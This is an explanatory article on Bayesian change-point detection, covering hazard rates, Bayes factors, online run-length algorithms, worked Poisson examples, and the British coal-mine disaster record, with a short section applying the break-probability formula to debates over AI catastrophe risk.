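# Bayesian change-point inference and the prior probability of a break

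## What is a change point, and why does it matter for base rates?

A change point is a moment when the process behind a series of data changes, so that the frequencies of the earlier period no longer hold in the later one. Statisticians have worked on finding such moments since the 1950s. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) lists applications including industrial process control, brain recordings, DNA sequences, econometrics and the spread of disease. Bayesian methods estimate how likely it is that a break has happened at all, and how likely each possible date is. They require a prior probability of a break, set before seeing the data, and the results can depend heavily on it.

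Suppose a river town has flooded in 5 of the last 100 years, and a forecaster puts the chance of a flood next year at 5%. That figure is a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. The cases counted, here the 100 years, are called the reference class. Using the base rate as a forecast assumes that whatever governed flooding in those years will still govern it next year. If a developer paved the hills upstream last winter, rain now reaches the river faster, but the 5% reflects only how often the river flooded before the paving.

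### Regimes, breaks and hazard rates

A regime is a stretch of time in which the generating process stays the same. A change point, or break, ends one regime and begins another. In the model that Adams and MacKay use, the observations within a regime are independent draws from a single probability distribution with fixed parameters, and each break introduces new parameters that are independent of the old ones. For the river town, the only parameter is the yearly chance of a flood. Two flood years in a row do not amount to a break, since a constant 5% yearly chance will occasionally produce them. The definition suits abrupt changes better than slow ones, although a model can approximate slow drift by allowing a small break in every period.

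There are two rival hypotheses for any forecast. The continuity hypothesis is that the old regime, and with it the old base rate, still holds over the forecast period. The break hypothesis is that a new regime has begun or will begin in that period. The probability of the break hypothesis is called the break probability, *p*.

One way to calculate *p* is from a hazard rate, the probability that a break occurs in the next time step given that the current regime has lasted until now. The simplest choice is a hazard rate that stays constant however long the regime has lasted, which equals 1/λ if regimes last λ steps on average. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a break probability of 9.6% over a decade and 63% over a century (one minus 0.99 to the power of 10 or of 100), so a forecaster who can safely ignore breaks over one year may make a serious mistake by ignoring them over a century.

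Allowing for a change point can change a forecast considerably, as in the field's favourite test case, a record of accidents in British coal mines. The record lists the dates of explosions that killed ten or more men between March 1851 and March 1962. These explosions became rarer around 1890, not long after the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887. In *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*, Koop and Potter (2004) used the yearly counts to forecast the year after the record ends. The chance of two or more disasters in that year was above one in three under a model with no breaks, but roughly one in five under models that allowed one or two breaks, with uniform priors on their timing. The no-break forecast was higher because it averaged in the nineteenth-century decades when disasters were more common.

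Allowing for breaks was not enough to lower the figure. Koop and Potter also tried another widely used prior on the timing of breaks, which they had to adjust so that every break fell inside the record. After the adjustment, it put most of its weight on the final years. In the one-break version, 76% of the prior probability was on the last possible date. Forecasts under this prior were again above one in three. The likely reason is that a regime that began last year has left almost no data, so the forecast has to rely on the post-break prior, which is what the model assumed about the new regime's parameters before seeing any data from it. In the two-break model, that prior had a mean of three disasters a year. Koop and Potter conclude that "priors matter in change-point models".

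### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for revising a break probability is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor**

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. When each hypothesis makes a definite prediction, the Bayes factor is the ratio of their likelihoods.

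In the river town, suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the paving has changed the river. The yearly chance of a flood is still 5% if it hasn't and 25% if it has. The river floods that year. The Bayes factor is 25/5, or 5, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. A second flood the next year would multiply the odds by 5 again and raise the probability to 74%. A dry year is much weaker evidence. Its probability is 95% without a break and 75% with one, so the Bayes factor is about 0.79. If the first year had been dry, the engineer's probability would have fallen only from 10% to 8%. It takes about seven dry years to cancel the effect of one flood.

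A colleague who started at 1% and accepted every other number in the example would be at 5% after the first flood and 20% after the second. The two of them agree on how strong the evidence from the floods is, but they still disagree on how likely it is that the river has changed, because they started with different priors and two floods are too few to bring their estimates together.

In practice, the engineer would not know that the new flood chance is exactly 25%, and would instead spread belief over several values, such as an even split between 10% and 40%. The probability of a flood is then the average over those values. This average is the marginal likelihood, and in general the Bayes factor is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Here the average is still 25%, so the Bayes factor is still 5. The strength of the evidence for a break depends on what the engineer expects a break to look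 like. If the engineer had expected only a mild change, with an average flood chance of 10%, the same flood would have given a Bayes factor of 2.

With enough data, the prior odds can stop mattering. For the coal-mine record, Koop and Potter report log marginal likelihoods of −206.21 for no break and −176.76 for one break with a uniform prior on its date. The difference of 29.45 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about six trillion. Someone who gave a break a one-in-a-million chance beforehand would be almost certain of it after seeing the data. But that record includes more than seventy years of data from after the break, and a forecaster considering a possible break next year has no data from after it.

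### The forecast with two regimes

Call the risk of some event under continuity *R*c and the risk after a break *R*b, both over the same period. Since either a break comes in that period or it does not, the overall forecast is a weighted average:

**forecast = (1 − *p*) × *R*c + *p* × *R*b**

A plain base-rate forecast is the special case where *p* is zero. *R*b is the risk over the whole period given that a break occurs at some point during it, so it already accounts for the chance that the break comes late and leaves little time for harm.

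Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% per century if there is no break and 20% per century if there is one.

| Break probability *p* | Forecast | Share of the forecast that comes from the break term |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | none |
| 1% | 0.30% | 67% |
| 10% | 2.09% | 96% |
| 50% | 10.05% | over 99% |

Even a 1% probability of a break triples the forecast. The historical record and the possibility of a break contribute equally when *p* is about 0.5%, and above that the possibility of a break contributes more. Suppose that *p* is 10% and a historian finds good reason to halve the risk under continuity. The forecast falls only from 2.09% to about 2.05%, whereas halving *p* would lower it to 1.10%. Under these conditions, even careful further study of the old regime is of almost no use to the forecaster.

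The probability of a break, *p*, matters to a forecast when a break would make the event much more or much less likely. If the risk after a break were 0.2%, only twice the 0.1% risk under continuity, raising *p* from 1% to 50% would move the forecast from 0.101% to 0.15%, and few people would care about the difference.

### The dispute over artificial intelligence

Much of the argument about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe fits this formula. Call people who give such a catastrophe a low probability optimists and people who give it a high one pessimists. Optimists point out that people have industrialised, split the atom and built global communication networks, often amid predictions of ruin, and no technology has yet brought civilisation down. Pessimists mostly accept this record but deny that it applies, because humans were the most capable agents on the planet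 throughout it and AI may end that regime. An optimist can answer that the record already contains several technologies without precedent, and that AI belongs in the same reference class. On this reading, both camps could agree exactly on the historical base rate and still disagree widely about the risk, because they start from different values of *p*.

People with very different views about AI can arrive at the same forecast, because the formula multiplies the probability of a break by the risk that follows it. Suppose two people both put the risk under continuity at 0.1%. If one thinks a break has a 1% chance and would bring a 20% risk, and the other thinks it has a 50% chance and would bring a 0.5% risk, both forecast about 0.3%. Their estimates also depend on what they mean by "break". If it means that AI takes over most paid work, *p* may be high and the risk that follows modest, whereas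 if it means that humans lose control of AI systems, *p* is lower and the risk much higher. Two people who compare their values of *p* without agreeing on a definition may be comparing the probabilities of different events.

### A short history of the method

The statistician Nobuhisa Kashiwagi traces the change-point problem to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial inspection. Page's chart, the CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total of how far measurements stray from their target and signals when the total grows too large. A persistent shift too small to stand out in any one sample builds up in the total (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). Page's method uses no prior. Shiryaev introduced one in 1963, with what amounts to a constant hazard rate for the break. According to Karunamuni and Zhang (1996, *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*), he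 showed that the best policy is to stop the process as soon as the posterior probability of a break passes a fixed level. The time between the break and that moment is the detection delay.

Shiryaev's problem had a single break. Lai and Xing (2011), in *A Simple Bayesian Approach to Multiple Change-Points*, trace the Bayesian treatment of several breaks to Chernoff and Zacks in 1964, whose model gives the mean of the series the same chance of shifting by a random amount in every period. Smith (1975), in *A Bayesian approach to inference about a change-point*, considered a single break again and worked out the posterior probability of each possible break date, with detailed results for yes-or-no data and normally distributed measurements.

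Barry and Hartigan extended this in 1993 to an unknown number of breaks, with a probability of a break at every position in the series. Erdman and Emerson's *bcp* (2007) implemented the method in software and compared it with methods that return only a list of dates. On quarterly American real interest rates from 1961 to 1986, Barry and Hartigan's method and one of the others both found breaks in 1972, 1979 and 1981. The other method also listed a break near the end of 1982 without distinguishing it from the rest, while the Bayesian analysis gave it a noticeable but lower probability. Siddhartha Chib's *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (1998) made larger models practical. Chib treated the series as moving through numbered regimes in order, never returning to an earlier one, and let the probability of leaving differ between regimes. This removed the need to search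 every possible combination of dates.

Most of this Bayesian work analyzed records that were already complete. A forecaster has to revise the break probability as each observation arrives, and in 2007 two teams published exact algorithms for doing so. Fearnhead and Liu presented theirs in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*. Adams and MacKay's version tracks the run length, which is the number of time steps since the last change point.

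## How does Bayesian online change-point detection work?

The algorithm of Adams and MacKay is called "online" because it updates after every new observation. Each update gives a probability to every possible length of the current regime, called the run length. With four years of data, the regime may have lasted four, three, two, one or zero years. The probabilities of these run lengths add up to one and form the run-length distribution. When a break happens, probability moves from long run lengths to short ones over the next few observations.

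Fearnhead and Liu published a closely related algorithm in the same year. It tracks the possible dates of the last change point or, equivalently, the time since it. It also allows several kinds of model within a regime, such as regression curves with different numbers of terms. Because the algorithm can store the distribution from every step, a user can draw complete histories of past breaks at random. The user draws a date for the latest break from the current distribution, goes back to the distribution stored at that date, draws the break before it, and repeats this until the start of the record.

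### One round of the calculation

From one observation to the next, a run length can only grow by one or drop to zero. This keeps the bookkeeping small, since the program never has to list every combination of past breaks. It stores a weight for each run length *r*, which is the joint probability of that run length and all the data so far. When a new observation *x* arrives, the program goes through six steps, with *H* standing for the hazard rate:

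1. For each run length *r*, calculate π(*r*), the probability of *x* given only the last *r* observations.
2. Multiply the weight of each *r* by π(*r*) and by 1 − *H*. The result is the new weight of run length *r* + 1, where the regime continues.
3. Multiply the weight of each *r* by π(*r*) and by *H*, and add up the results. The sum is the new weight of run length zero, where the regime has just ended.
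4. Add up all the new weights and divide each by the total, which turns them into probabilities. The total itself is the marginal likelihood of the data so far.
5. Update the summary of the data that belongs to each run length.
6. Forecast the next observation by averaging the predictions for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

Adams and MacKay describe this as message passing, because each run length hands its weight on to two successors, one where the regime grows and one where it ends. In symbols, steps 1 to 3 are a single recursion:

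**P(*r*ₜ, *x*₁:ₜ) = Σ P(*r*ₜ | *r*ₜ₋₁) × P(*x*ₜ | *r*ₜ₋₁, data since the last break) × P(*r*ₜ₋₁, *x*₁:ₜ₋₁)**

The sum runs over all previous run lengths. The first factor equals *H* if the run length drops to zero, 1 − *H* if it grows by one, and zero otherwise.

Step 5 takes little computation for many common distributions, because a few running totals, called sufficient statistics, contain all the information in the data about the parameters. For example, the Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is unknown and has a gamma prior with parameters *a* and *b*, each new count adds its value to *a* and one to *b*, and the expected rate is *a*/*b*. A new regime starts from the original *a* and *b*.

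The program also needs starting probabilities for the run length. If a regime is known to begin with the first observation, as at the start of a game, run length zero gets all the probability. If the record begins partway through a regime, as climate records do, Adams and MacKay spread the probability over many run lengths, weighting each by how likely a regime is to last that long.

Run length zero means that the new regime starts with the next observation, so step 3 still predicts the current observation from the old regime's data, and that observation cannot count as evidence for the break. With a constant hazard, the probability of run length zero therefore equals *H* after every observation, whatever the data, and plotting it will not reveal breaks. The first evidence of a break appears one observation later, at run length one. In Fearnhead and Liu's version, the latest break considered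 lies just before the newest observation, so that observation already belongs to the new regime and can count as evidence for the break.

Only the predictions in step 1 depend on the kind of data, so a user can replace that part and keep the rest. *BLAST* (Zheng and Mak, 2025) does this for camera images, using a model of edges and shapes learned from earlier pictures. It then uses the run-length distribution to monitor a street for a car driving into view.

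### The hazard function

The hazard need not be the same at every run length. Adams and MacKay start from a prior distribution over how long regimes last, and derive the hazard from it:

**H(τ) = P(length = τ) / P(length ≥ τ)**

Suppose a regime is equally likely to last any whole number of years from 1 to 10. The hazard is 1/10 in the first year and rises to 1/2 in the ninth. In the tenth year it is 1, because a regime that has survived nine years must end then. A rising hazard like this suits a machine part that wears out, while a falling one suits arrangements that become more stable the longer they last.

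A constant hazard of 1/λ means that regime lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean λ. To last exactly *g* steps, a regime must survive *g* − 1 chances to end and then end at the next one, which has probability (1 − 1/λ)^(*g*−1) × 1/λ. Conversely, geometric lengths imply a constant hazard. The probability that a regime lasts at least τ steps is (1 − 1/λ)^(τ−1), and dividing the probability of length τ by this gives 1/λ for every τ. A regime that has lasted a thousand steps is therefore as likely to end at the next step as one that has just begun.

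A constant hazard is convenient, but it implies that the most likely regime length is one step. If the mean length λ is 250 steps, half of all regimes end within 173. Fearnhead and Liu point out that a constant hazard also puts a binomial prior on the number of breaks.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster counts some rare event each year and records 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the rate in any regime has a gamma prior with *a* = *b* = 1, so before seeing data the forecaster expects about one event a year. To keep the arithmetic short, we compare only the case of no break with the case of one break just before the first 3. The full algorithm also considers breaks in other years and combinations of breaks.

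With an unknown rate, the probability of a count of 3 is

**P(3) = [*a*(*a* + 1)(*a* + 2) / 6] × (*b* / (*b* + 1))^*a* × (1 / (*b* + 1))³**

If there was no break, *a* is still 1 and the four zeros have raised *b* to 5. The expected rate is then 0.2 a year, and the probability of a 3 is 5/6 × 1/216, or 0.39%. If a new regime began that year, *a* and *b* are both still 1, and the probability of a 3 is 1/2 × 1/8, or 6.25%. The first 3 is therefore 16.2 times as likely if there was a break as if there was not.

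The second 3 adds less evidence for a break. Without a break, the first 3 has raised the expected rate from 0.2 to 0.67, so another 3 has a probability of 3.1%. With a break, the expected rate is now 2 and the probability is 14.6%. The ratio is about 4.6, and the two 3s together favour the break by about 75 to 1.

To turn these ratios into probabilities, the forecaster needs the prior odds of a break between the fourth and fifth years, which are *H* to 1 − *H*. The table gives the probability of a break for three hazards and continues through the seventh year, with a third 3 in that year.

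| Hazard | After the first 3 | After the second 3 | After a third 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 89% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 43% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 7% | 17% |

The forecast also depends on the hazard. After two 3s, the expected count for the following year is 2.33 if there was a break and 1 if there was none. Weighting these by the probabilities in the table, and ignoring the chance of another break, gives a forecast of 2.2 with a hazard of 0.1, 1.6 with 0.01 and 1.1 with 0.001.

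The detection delay depends on the hazard in the same way. After *k* consecutive 3s, the Bayes factor for the break is one fifth of ((5 + *k*)/(1 + *k*))^(3*k* + 1). With a threshold of 50%, a forecaster with a hazard of 0.1 detects the break at the first 3, one with 0.01 at the third, and one with 0.001 at the sixth. Each further 3 adds less evidence for the break than the one before, because the rate estimated under no break keeps rising towards the new level.

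The full algorithm, run on the same six counts with a hazard of 0.01 and a first regime that starts in year one, gives a 51% probability that no break occurred. The probability that a new regime began with the first count of 3 is 39%, and the probability that it began a year earlier is 6.5%, with the rest spread over the other years. The total probability of a break is therefore 49%, somewhat higher than the 43% from the two-way comparison, because a break in a neighbouring year would also explain the data fairly well.

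Deciding whether to announce a break at 49% requires a separate rule. Yoshizawa (2022) notes in *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* that Adams and MacKay gave none, and that later users have adopted various ones. Yoshizawa tracks the most probable run length and declares a break whenever it fails to grow. With a hazard of 0.01, this rule would not detect a break in the six counts above, because the most probable run length after the second 3 is still six years. A third 3 would reduce it to three years and trigger the rule.

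### Choosing the hazard

Adams and MacKay tested their algorithm on three real data sets and chose λ by hand for each. The length of each record divided by λ is roughly the number of breaks they assumed before looking at the data.

| Data | What a break changes | λ | Breaks expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,050 magnetic measurements from the drilling of a well | average level | 250 measurements | 16 |
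| Daily returns of the Dow Jones index, 1972 to 1975 | variance | 250 trading days | 3 |
| British coal-mining disasters, 1851 to 1962 | average rate | 1,000 weeks | 6 |

They gave no reasons for these values, though 250 trading days is about a year. In the well data, the drops in run length matched the visible jumps in the measurements, and jumps that large would probably have shown up under many other hazards. The choice of hazard matters more when the evidence is a handful of small counts, as in the worked example.

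Setting the hazard by hand is still common. *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (2026) calls a constant hazard the normal choice and runs the algorithm with λ = 100. *ARCADE* (2025), a method for robots that must adapt to changing conditions, recommends a break probability between 0.01 and 0.10 per step. A higher value makes the robot react faster to a real change, but also makes it discard good knowledge after a false alarm. The recommended range is a compromise between these two effects and is not based on a count of how often robots' conditions change.

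Some researchers have tried to make the result depend less on the chosen hazard. In *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection in the Covariance Structure*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that a badly chosen hazard or other setting made the original algorithm's predictions worse. Their method runs two statistical tests on a window of data around each date. If both tests indicate a break at that date, it replaces the hazard with a value close to one. If both indicate no break, it uses a value close to zero. If the tests are inconclusive, it keeps the constant hazard, so the result in those cases still depends on a number picked by hand. The window includes data from after the date, so the method has to wait for them. It also uses the same data to set the hazard and to make the predictions, so the hazard is no longer a prior in the strict sense.

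Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, show when the prior probability of a break does not matter. They consider a monitor that looks for a single break and raises an alarm when the posterior probability of a break passes a threshold. With a fixed prior probability, this is the same as raising the alarm when the Bayes factor passes a corresponding threshold. A prior of 1% with an alarm at 50% requires a Bayes factor of 99, and so does a prior of 10% with an alarm at about 92%, so these two monitors would always raise the alarm at the same moment. If an engineer adjusts the threshold until the monitor gives an acceptable number of false alarms on data without a break, changing the prior changes the threshold to match, and the alarms stay the same. The prior on when the break happened, given that there was one, still affects them.

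This works for the engineer because an alarm only has to sound at the right time. A forecaster cannot cancel the prior's effect this way, because they need the probability itself to weight the risk after a break against the risk without one.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the prior should account for the fact that monitoring has continued. Under a constant hazard, the prior probability that a break has already happened grows with every step. But if the people in charge would have intervened on detecting a break, continued monitoring is evidence against an early break, because they would probably have detected it by now. Yang and colleagues therefore hold the prior probability of a past break constant over time. In the version they test, they spread it evenly over all possible dates.

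Another way to set the hazard is to estimate it from earlier breaks in the same data, which requires a record that contains some.

### Computing cost

After *t* observations there are *t* + 1 possible run lengths, and the program has to update each one. The work per observation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the record, and the total work grows with its square. This is trivial for a century of yearly counts, but it soon becomes too much for a sensor that reports many times a second.

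To limit computation, Adams and MacKay drop the run lengths in the tail of the distribution once their total probability falls below a small threshold, such as one in 10,000. The average work per observation then depends on the typical run length rather than the length of the record. Fearnhead and Liu limit the number of candidate dates. When there are too many, they keep every date whose probability is above a cutoff and select randomly from the rest. They give each randomly selected date a probability equal to the cutoff, which is set so that every date keeps its correct probability on average. They prove that the cutoff also limits how much one round of random selection can distort the distribution.

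Such shortcuts can be risky when breaks are thought to be very rare. With a hazard of one in a million, every possible break starts with a probability far below a threshold of one in 10,000, and a program that discards the least likely candidates could delete the true break before any evidence for it arrives. Instead of discarding dates, Yang and colleagues merge neighbouring ones into intervals when they imply similar parameters for the new regime, because these dates will also lead to similar predictions later. In their tests, this gave more accurate estimates of when the break had happened than methods that drop dates.

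### The assumption that regimes are independent

Both 2007 algorithms treat regimes as independent, so estimates from the old regime don't carry over to the new one. In the worked example, the forecaster expects one event a year in a new regime, whether the old regime averaged 0.2 events or 20. This assumption makes the simple form of the recursion possible, because predictions for a given run length need only the data since the last break. It also explains why Adams and MacKay's forecasts for the well data became less certain immediately after each break, when almost no data from the new regime were available.

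The assumption is often wrong, since a factory that changes supplier will probably still produce bolts of about the same size. The algorithm can also become less reliable when data drift far from where the prior expects them. Yoshizawa generated two series of 100 points with a break every ten points. In the first, the average kept returning to zero, and the original algorithm found every break without delay. In the second, the average climbed in steps of 10 from 0 to 80 before dropping back to 70, and the algorithm found the breaks less and less reliably. The starting prior was centred on zero, so at a level of 70 or 80 the predictions for a young regime were so spread out that no new reading looked unusual. Yoshizawa's fix resets the model after each detected break and measures the new regime's data relative to its first observation. This keeps the prior close to the data, but the program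 discards useful data if it detects a break that did not happen.

Other methods let the old regime inform the new one. *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* (Fearnhead and Liu, 2011) lets each regime's parameters depend on those of the regime before, but the answer is then approximate. Yang and colleagues can do this much more easily because they allow at most one break. A user of their method can put a prior on the size of the jump, so that the new average is the old one plus a change that is probably modest. The same approach covers breaks in a trend, where a line bends but does not jump. In *ARCADE*, a separate setting controls how much the robot forgets at a break, and the recommended values keep part of what it had learned.

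### Outliers mistaken for breaks

A single strange observation can be the start of a new regime or an outlier, such as a faulty reading. The original model has no category for outliers, so the program has to treat the reading either as an unlikely event in the old regime or as a break. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) notes that an extreme enough outlier can produce two false breaks, one just before it and one just after. Each break multiplies the prior probability by about *H*, but if the reading is improbable enough under the old regime, two breaks are still the more probable explanation.

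The remedy proposed there is to assume a distribution with heavy tails, which makes extreme values less surprising within a regime. Under a normal distribution, the density six standard deviations from the average is about six billionths. Under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed choice, the density six units from the centre is about 360,000 times higher. The drawback is that the first readings after a real break are also less surprising, so the program takes longer to detect it.

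A single observation may not be enough to distinguish a break from an outlier, even in principle. In the simulations in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026), both produce a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. Later values stay near the new level after a break but return to the old one after an outlier. The first unusual value is equally likely under both explanations, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If outliers are ten times as common as breaks, an unusual value is ten times as likely to be an outlier, however far it lies from the old level. Only later observations can change these odds. In the worked example, if the sixth count had been 0 instead of 3, the Bayes factor for the break would have fallen from 16.2 to 5.9, and another 0 would have lowered it to 3.2.

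Outliers can also last for several observations, as when an accident disrupts traffic for an hour. *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (Chen and Wu, 2025) extends Adams and MacKay's algorithm to handle such cases. The model has one prior probability for a change of any kind and another for the end of a temporary disturbance. The user also sets a maximum length for disturbances. If the data return to normal within that time, the program classifies the episode as temporary. Otherwise, it reports a break.

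Chen and Wu compared the methods on 1,000 simulated series, each with six real breaks and a short disturbance every 100 points. The original algorithm found 97% of the real breaks, but only 29% of the breaks it reported were correct. Their method also found 97%, and 94% of the breaks it reported were correct. They set the maximum length of a disturbance to four points, which was the true value in the simulation. Someone monitoring an unfamiliar series would have to guess this length, and if the guess were too low, the method would report longer disturbances as breaks.

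## How is "nothing has changed" weighed against "there was a break"?

A statistician with a complete record can compare two models of it, one with a single regime and one with a break, rather than revise probabilities after every observation as an online algorithm does. The comparison uses the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods. The break model has extra unknowns, the date of the break and the parameters of the new regime, and how the statistician handles them can decide the result.

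### Averaging over dates and rates

The marginal likelihood of the no-break model is the probability of the record averaged over all values of a single rate, weighted by the prior on that rate. The one-break model also requires an average over dates:

**P(data | one break) = Σ P(date) × P(data up to the date) × P(data after it)**

The sum runs over every possible date, and each of the last two factors is an average over the rates its regime might have had.

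The six counts from the previous section were 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3. With the same gamma prior (*a* = *b* = 1), a regime of *n* years with *S* events in total contributes a factor of *S*!/(*n* + 1)^(*S*+1), apart from a constant that cancels out of every comparison. Without a break, *n* and *S* are both 6 and the result is 0.00087. With a break after the fourth year, the two regimes contribute 1/5 and 720/3⁷, whose product is 0.066. The ratio of the second result to the first is 75, which the forecaster also got earlier by taking the two 3s one at a time. Breaks at the other possible dates give much smaller products.

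| Last year of the old regime | Bayes factor against no break |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 75.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| Average over the five dates | 19.0 |

If all five dates are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor for a break at an unknown date is 19. This is lower than the 75 for a break known to be at year four, because year four has only a fifth of the prior probability and the other dates add little. Uncertainty about the rates lowers the Bayes factor even more. With the best-fitting rates, 0 and 3 a year with a break and 1 a year without, the data would be 729 times as probable with a break. Averaging over the possible rates reduces this to 75.

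These reductions stop the more flexible model from being preferred merely because it can fit more patterns. Someone who notices a jump in a chart, puts the break there and reports the evidence for that date alone would overstate the evidence by a factor of four in this example, and by a factor of up to 111 in a record of 112 years. A narrower prior on the date is legitimate if the reason for it came from outside the data, such as a law passed in a known year.

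Without such a reason, the usual choice is to treat all dates as equally likely. Hinoveanu, Leisen and Villa (2017), in *Bayesian Loss-based Approach to Change Point Analysis*, derive this choice from a more general rule. They ask how much a statistician would lose by excluding a date that turned out to be the true one. The loss depends on how well the best remaining date can replace it. That date is always a neighbour one step away, which assigns only one observation to the wrong regime. The loss is therefore the same for every date, so every date gets the same prior probability. Their method has no such default for the parameters within each regime, where a subjective prior can be used as long as it is proper, meaning that its total probability is one.

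### The Lindley–Bartlett effect

A forecaster with no idea what a new regime would look like may want a very wide post-break prior, so as not to rule anything out. Suppose the forecaster keeps the gamma prior for the old regime but treats every new rate from 0 to some maximum *W* as equally likely. For a break just before the first 3, the Bayes factor is then about 1,287 divided by *W*:

- If *W* is 10 events a year, the data favour the break by 129 to 1.
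- If *W* is 100, they favour it by 13 to 1.
- If *W* is 1,000, they favour it by only 1.3 to 1.
- If *W* is 10,000, they favour no break by almost 8 to 1.

The counts are the same in all four cases. A prior that extends to 10,000 events a year puts nearly all its probability on rates at which a count of 3 would be practically impossible. The rates that fit the data well have almost no weight in the average, so the break model as a whole predicts the data badly.

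The effect goes back to two papers from 1957. Dennis Lindley showed that a large sample can count strongly against a hypothesis in an ordinary significance test while the Bayes factor supports the same hypothesis. M. S. Bartlett then pointed out that Lindley had left out the width of the prior, and that the answer depends directly on it. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives a general formula. Applied to a series whose old average is known exactly, it reads:

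**Bayes factor for no break ≈ (τ / σ) × exp(−*z*² / 2)**

Here σ is the uncertainty in the measured new average, τ is the width of the prior on that average, and *z* is the distance between the old and new averages in units of σ. The approximation holds when τ is much larger than σ. Most scientists would consider a shift of three standard errors good evidence of a change. For a shift of that size, the Bayes factor favours a break by about 9 to 1 if the prior is 10 times as wide as the measurement uncertainty. It is neutral at 90 times as wide, and at 1,000 times it favours no break by about 11 to 1. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) notes that in the limit of an infinitely wide prior, the Bayes factor favours no break whatever the data are.

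People who know Bayesian methods mainly from estimation may not expect the prior to matter this much, because its influence on an estimated rate usually fades as data accumulate. In a comparison of two models, the prior width τ never drops out of the formula, although a real break will eventually produce a *z* large enough to outweigh any fixed width. The Bayes factor itself contains the post-break prior. Cousins adds that textbooks often introduce the Bayes factor as the number by which the data multiply the prior odds, which gives the impression that everything subjective is in the odds.

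*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that the result is a paradox only for those who believe that a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge. The example supports this, because a uniform prior from 0 to 10,000 implies a 99% chance that the new rate is above 100 a year, a strong claim that an ignorant forecaster probably wouldn't want to make.

A claim about a break therefore needs two priors, one on whether a break happened and one on what would follow it. Suppose two forecasters both give a break in the six counts a 10% chance at that date, but one sets the maximum new rate at 10 and the other at 1,000. After seeing the same counts, the first gives the break a 93% probability and the second about 13%. Their prior break probabilities are identical, so the gap comes from their priors on the new rate. *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability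 Revisited"* (2010) likewise concludes from Bartlett's correction that two Bayesians could strongly disagree.

### How vague priors delay detection

In *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, Ross (2013) measured the effect in simulations. He generated 10,000 series of exponentially distributed values, such as the waiting times between machine failures, in which the rate rose from 1 to 3 after about 50 observations. He then ran Fearnhead and Liu's algorithm with several priors on the rate and raised an alarm once the probability that no break had occurred fell below 20%.

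Three of the priors had a mean of 1 and became vaguer, with variances of 1, 10 and 100. The average times to the alarm were 69, 72 and 81 observations. These figures appear to count from the start of the series, which would put the alarms about 19, 22 and 31 observations after the break. Ross also tried the Jeffreys prior, a standard "non-informative" choice, which is improper for this problem because its total probability is infinite. The algorithm never detected the break with that prior.

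A vague prior was not the worst choice in a second set of simulations, where the rate rose from 5 to 10. The prior with mean 1 and variance 1 gives very little probability to rates that high, and with it the alarm took 187 observations on average. The prior with variance 100 did slightly better, at 170. A prior centred on 7.5, midway between the two true rates, reduced the average to 99. With a less demanding alarm threshold, this informative prior was also faster and gave fewer false alarms than Ross's own test, which uses no prior. But Ross knew the true rates when he chose it, so his results show the value of good information about the new regime, which a forecaster facing an unfamiliar break would not have.

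### One break or two in the coal mines

The coal-mining record contains 112 yearly counts, which easily decide one of these comparisons but leave another almost undecided. Koop and Potter could calculate the marginal likelihoods exactly because Poisson counts with a gamma prior give a simple formula for each regime, as in the six-count example, and a computer can add up the results for every possible date. The table gives the logarithms of the marginal likelihoods and the corresponding Bayes factors against no break. Its last three rows use priors on the timing of breaks that are explained below.

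| Model and prior on the timing of breaks | Log marginal likelihood | Bayes factor against no break |
|---|---|---|
| No break | −206.21 | 1 |
| One break, uniform | −176.76 | 6.2 trillion |
| Two breaks, uniform | −177.35 | 3.4 trillion |
| One break, Chib's prior | −178.35 | 1.3 trillion |
| Two breaks, Chib's prior | −178.96 | 0.7 trillion |
| Two breaks, the second possibly after 1962 | −177.19 | 4.0 trillion |

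The evidence for the first break would outweigh even a one-in-a-million prior. The Bayes factor of about 6 × 10¹² already includes the penalty for not knowing the date, which is at most a factor of 111, and changing the prior on the date reduces the Bayes factor only to about 10¹². One of the rival methods tested in *Semi-parametric Bayesian change-point model based on the Dirichlet process* (2018) found a single regime in these data, but given the marginal likelihoods, that result probably reflects the method's assumptions rather than the record.

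The case for a second break is far weaker. With uniform priors on the dates, the data favour one break over two by a factor of only e^0.59, or about 1.8. Someone who began with even odds would end up giving one break a probability of 64%. A historian of mining who thought beforehand that two breaks were three times as likely as one would end up giving two breaks a probability of 62%. The data change both people's probabilities only slightly, so which model comes out ahead depends on the prior.

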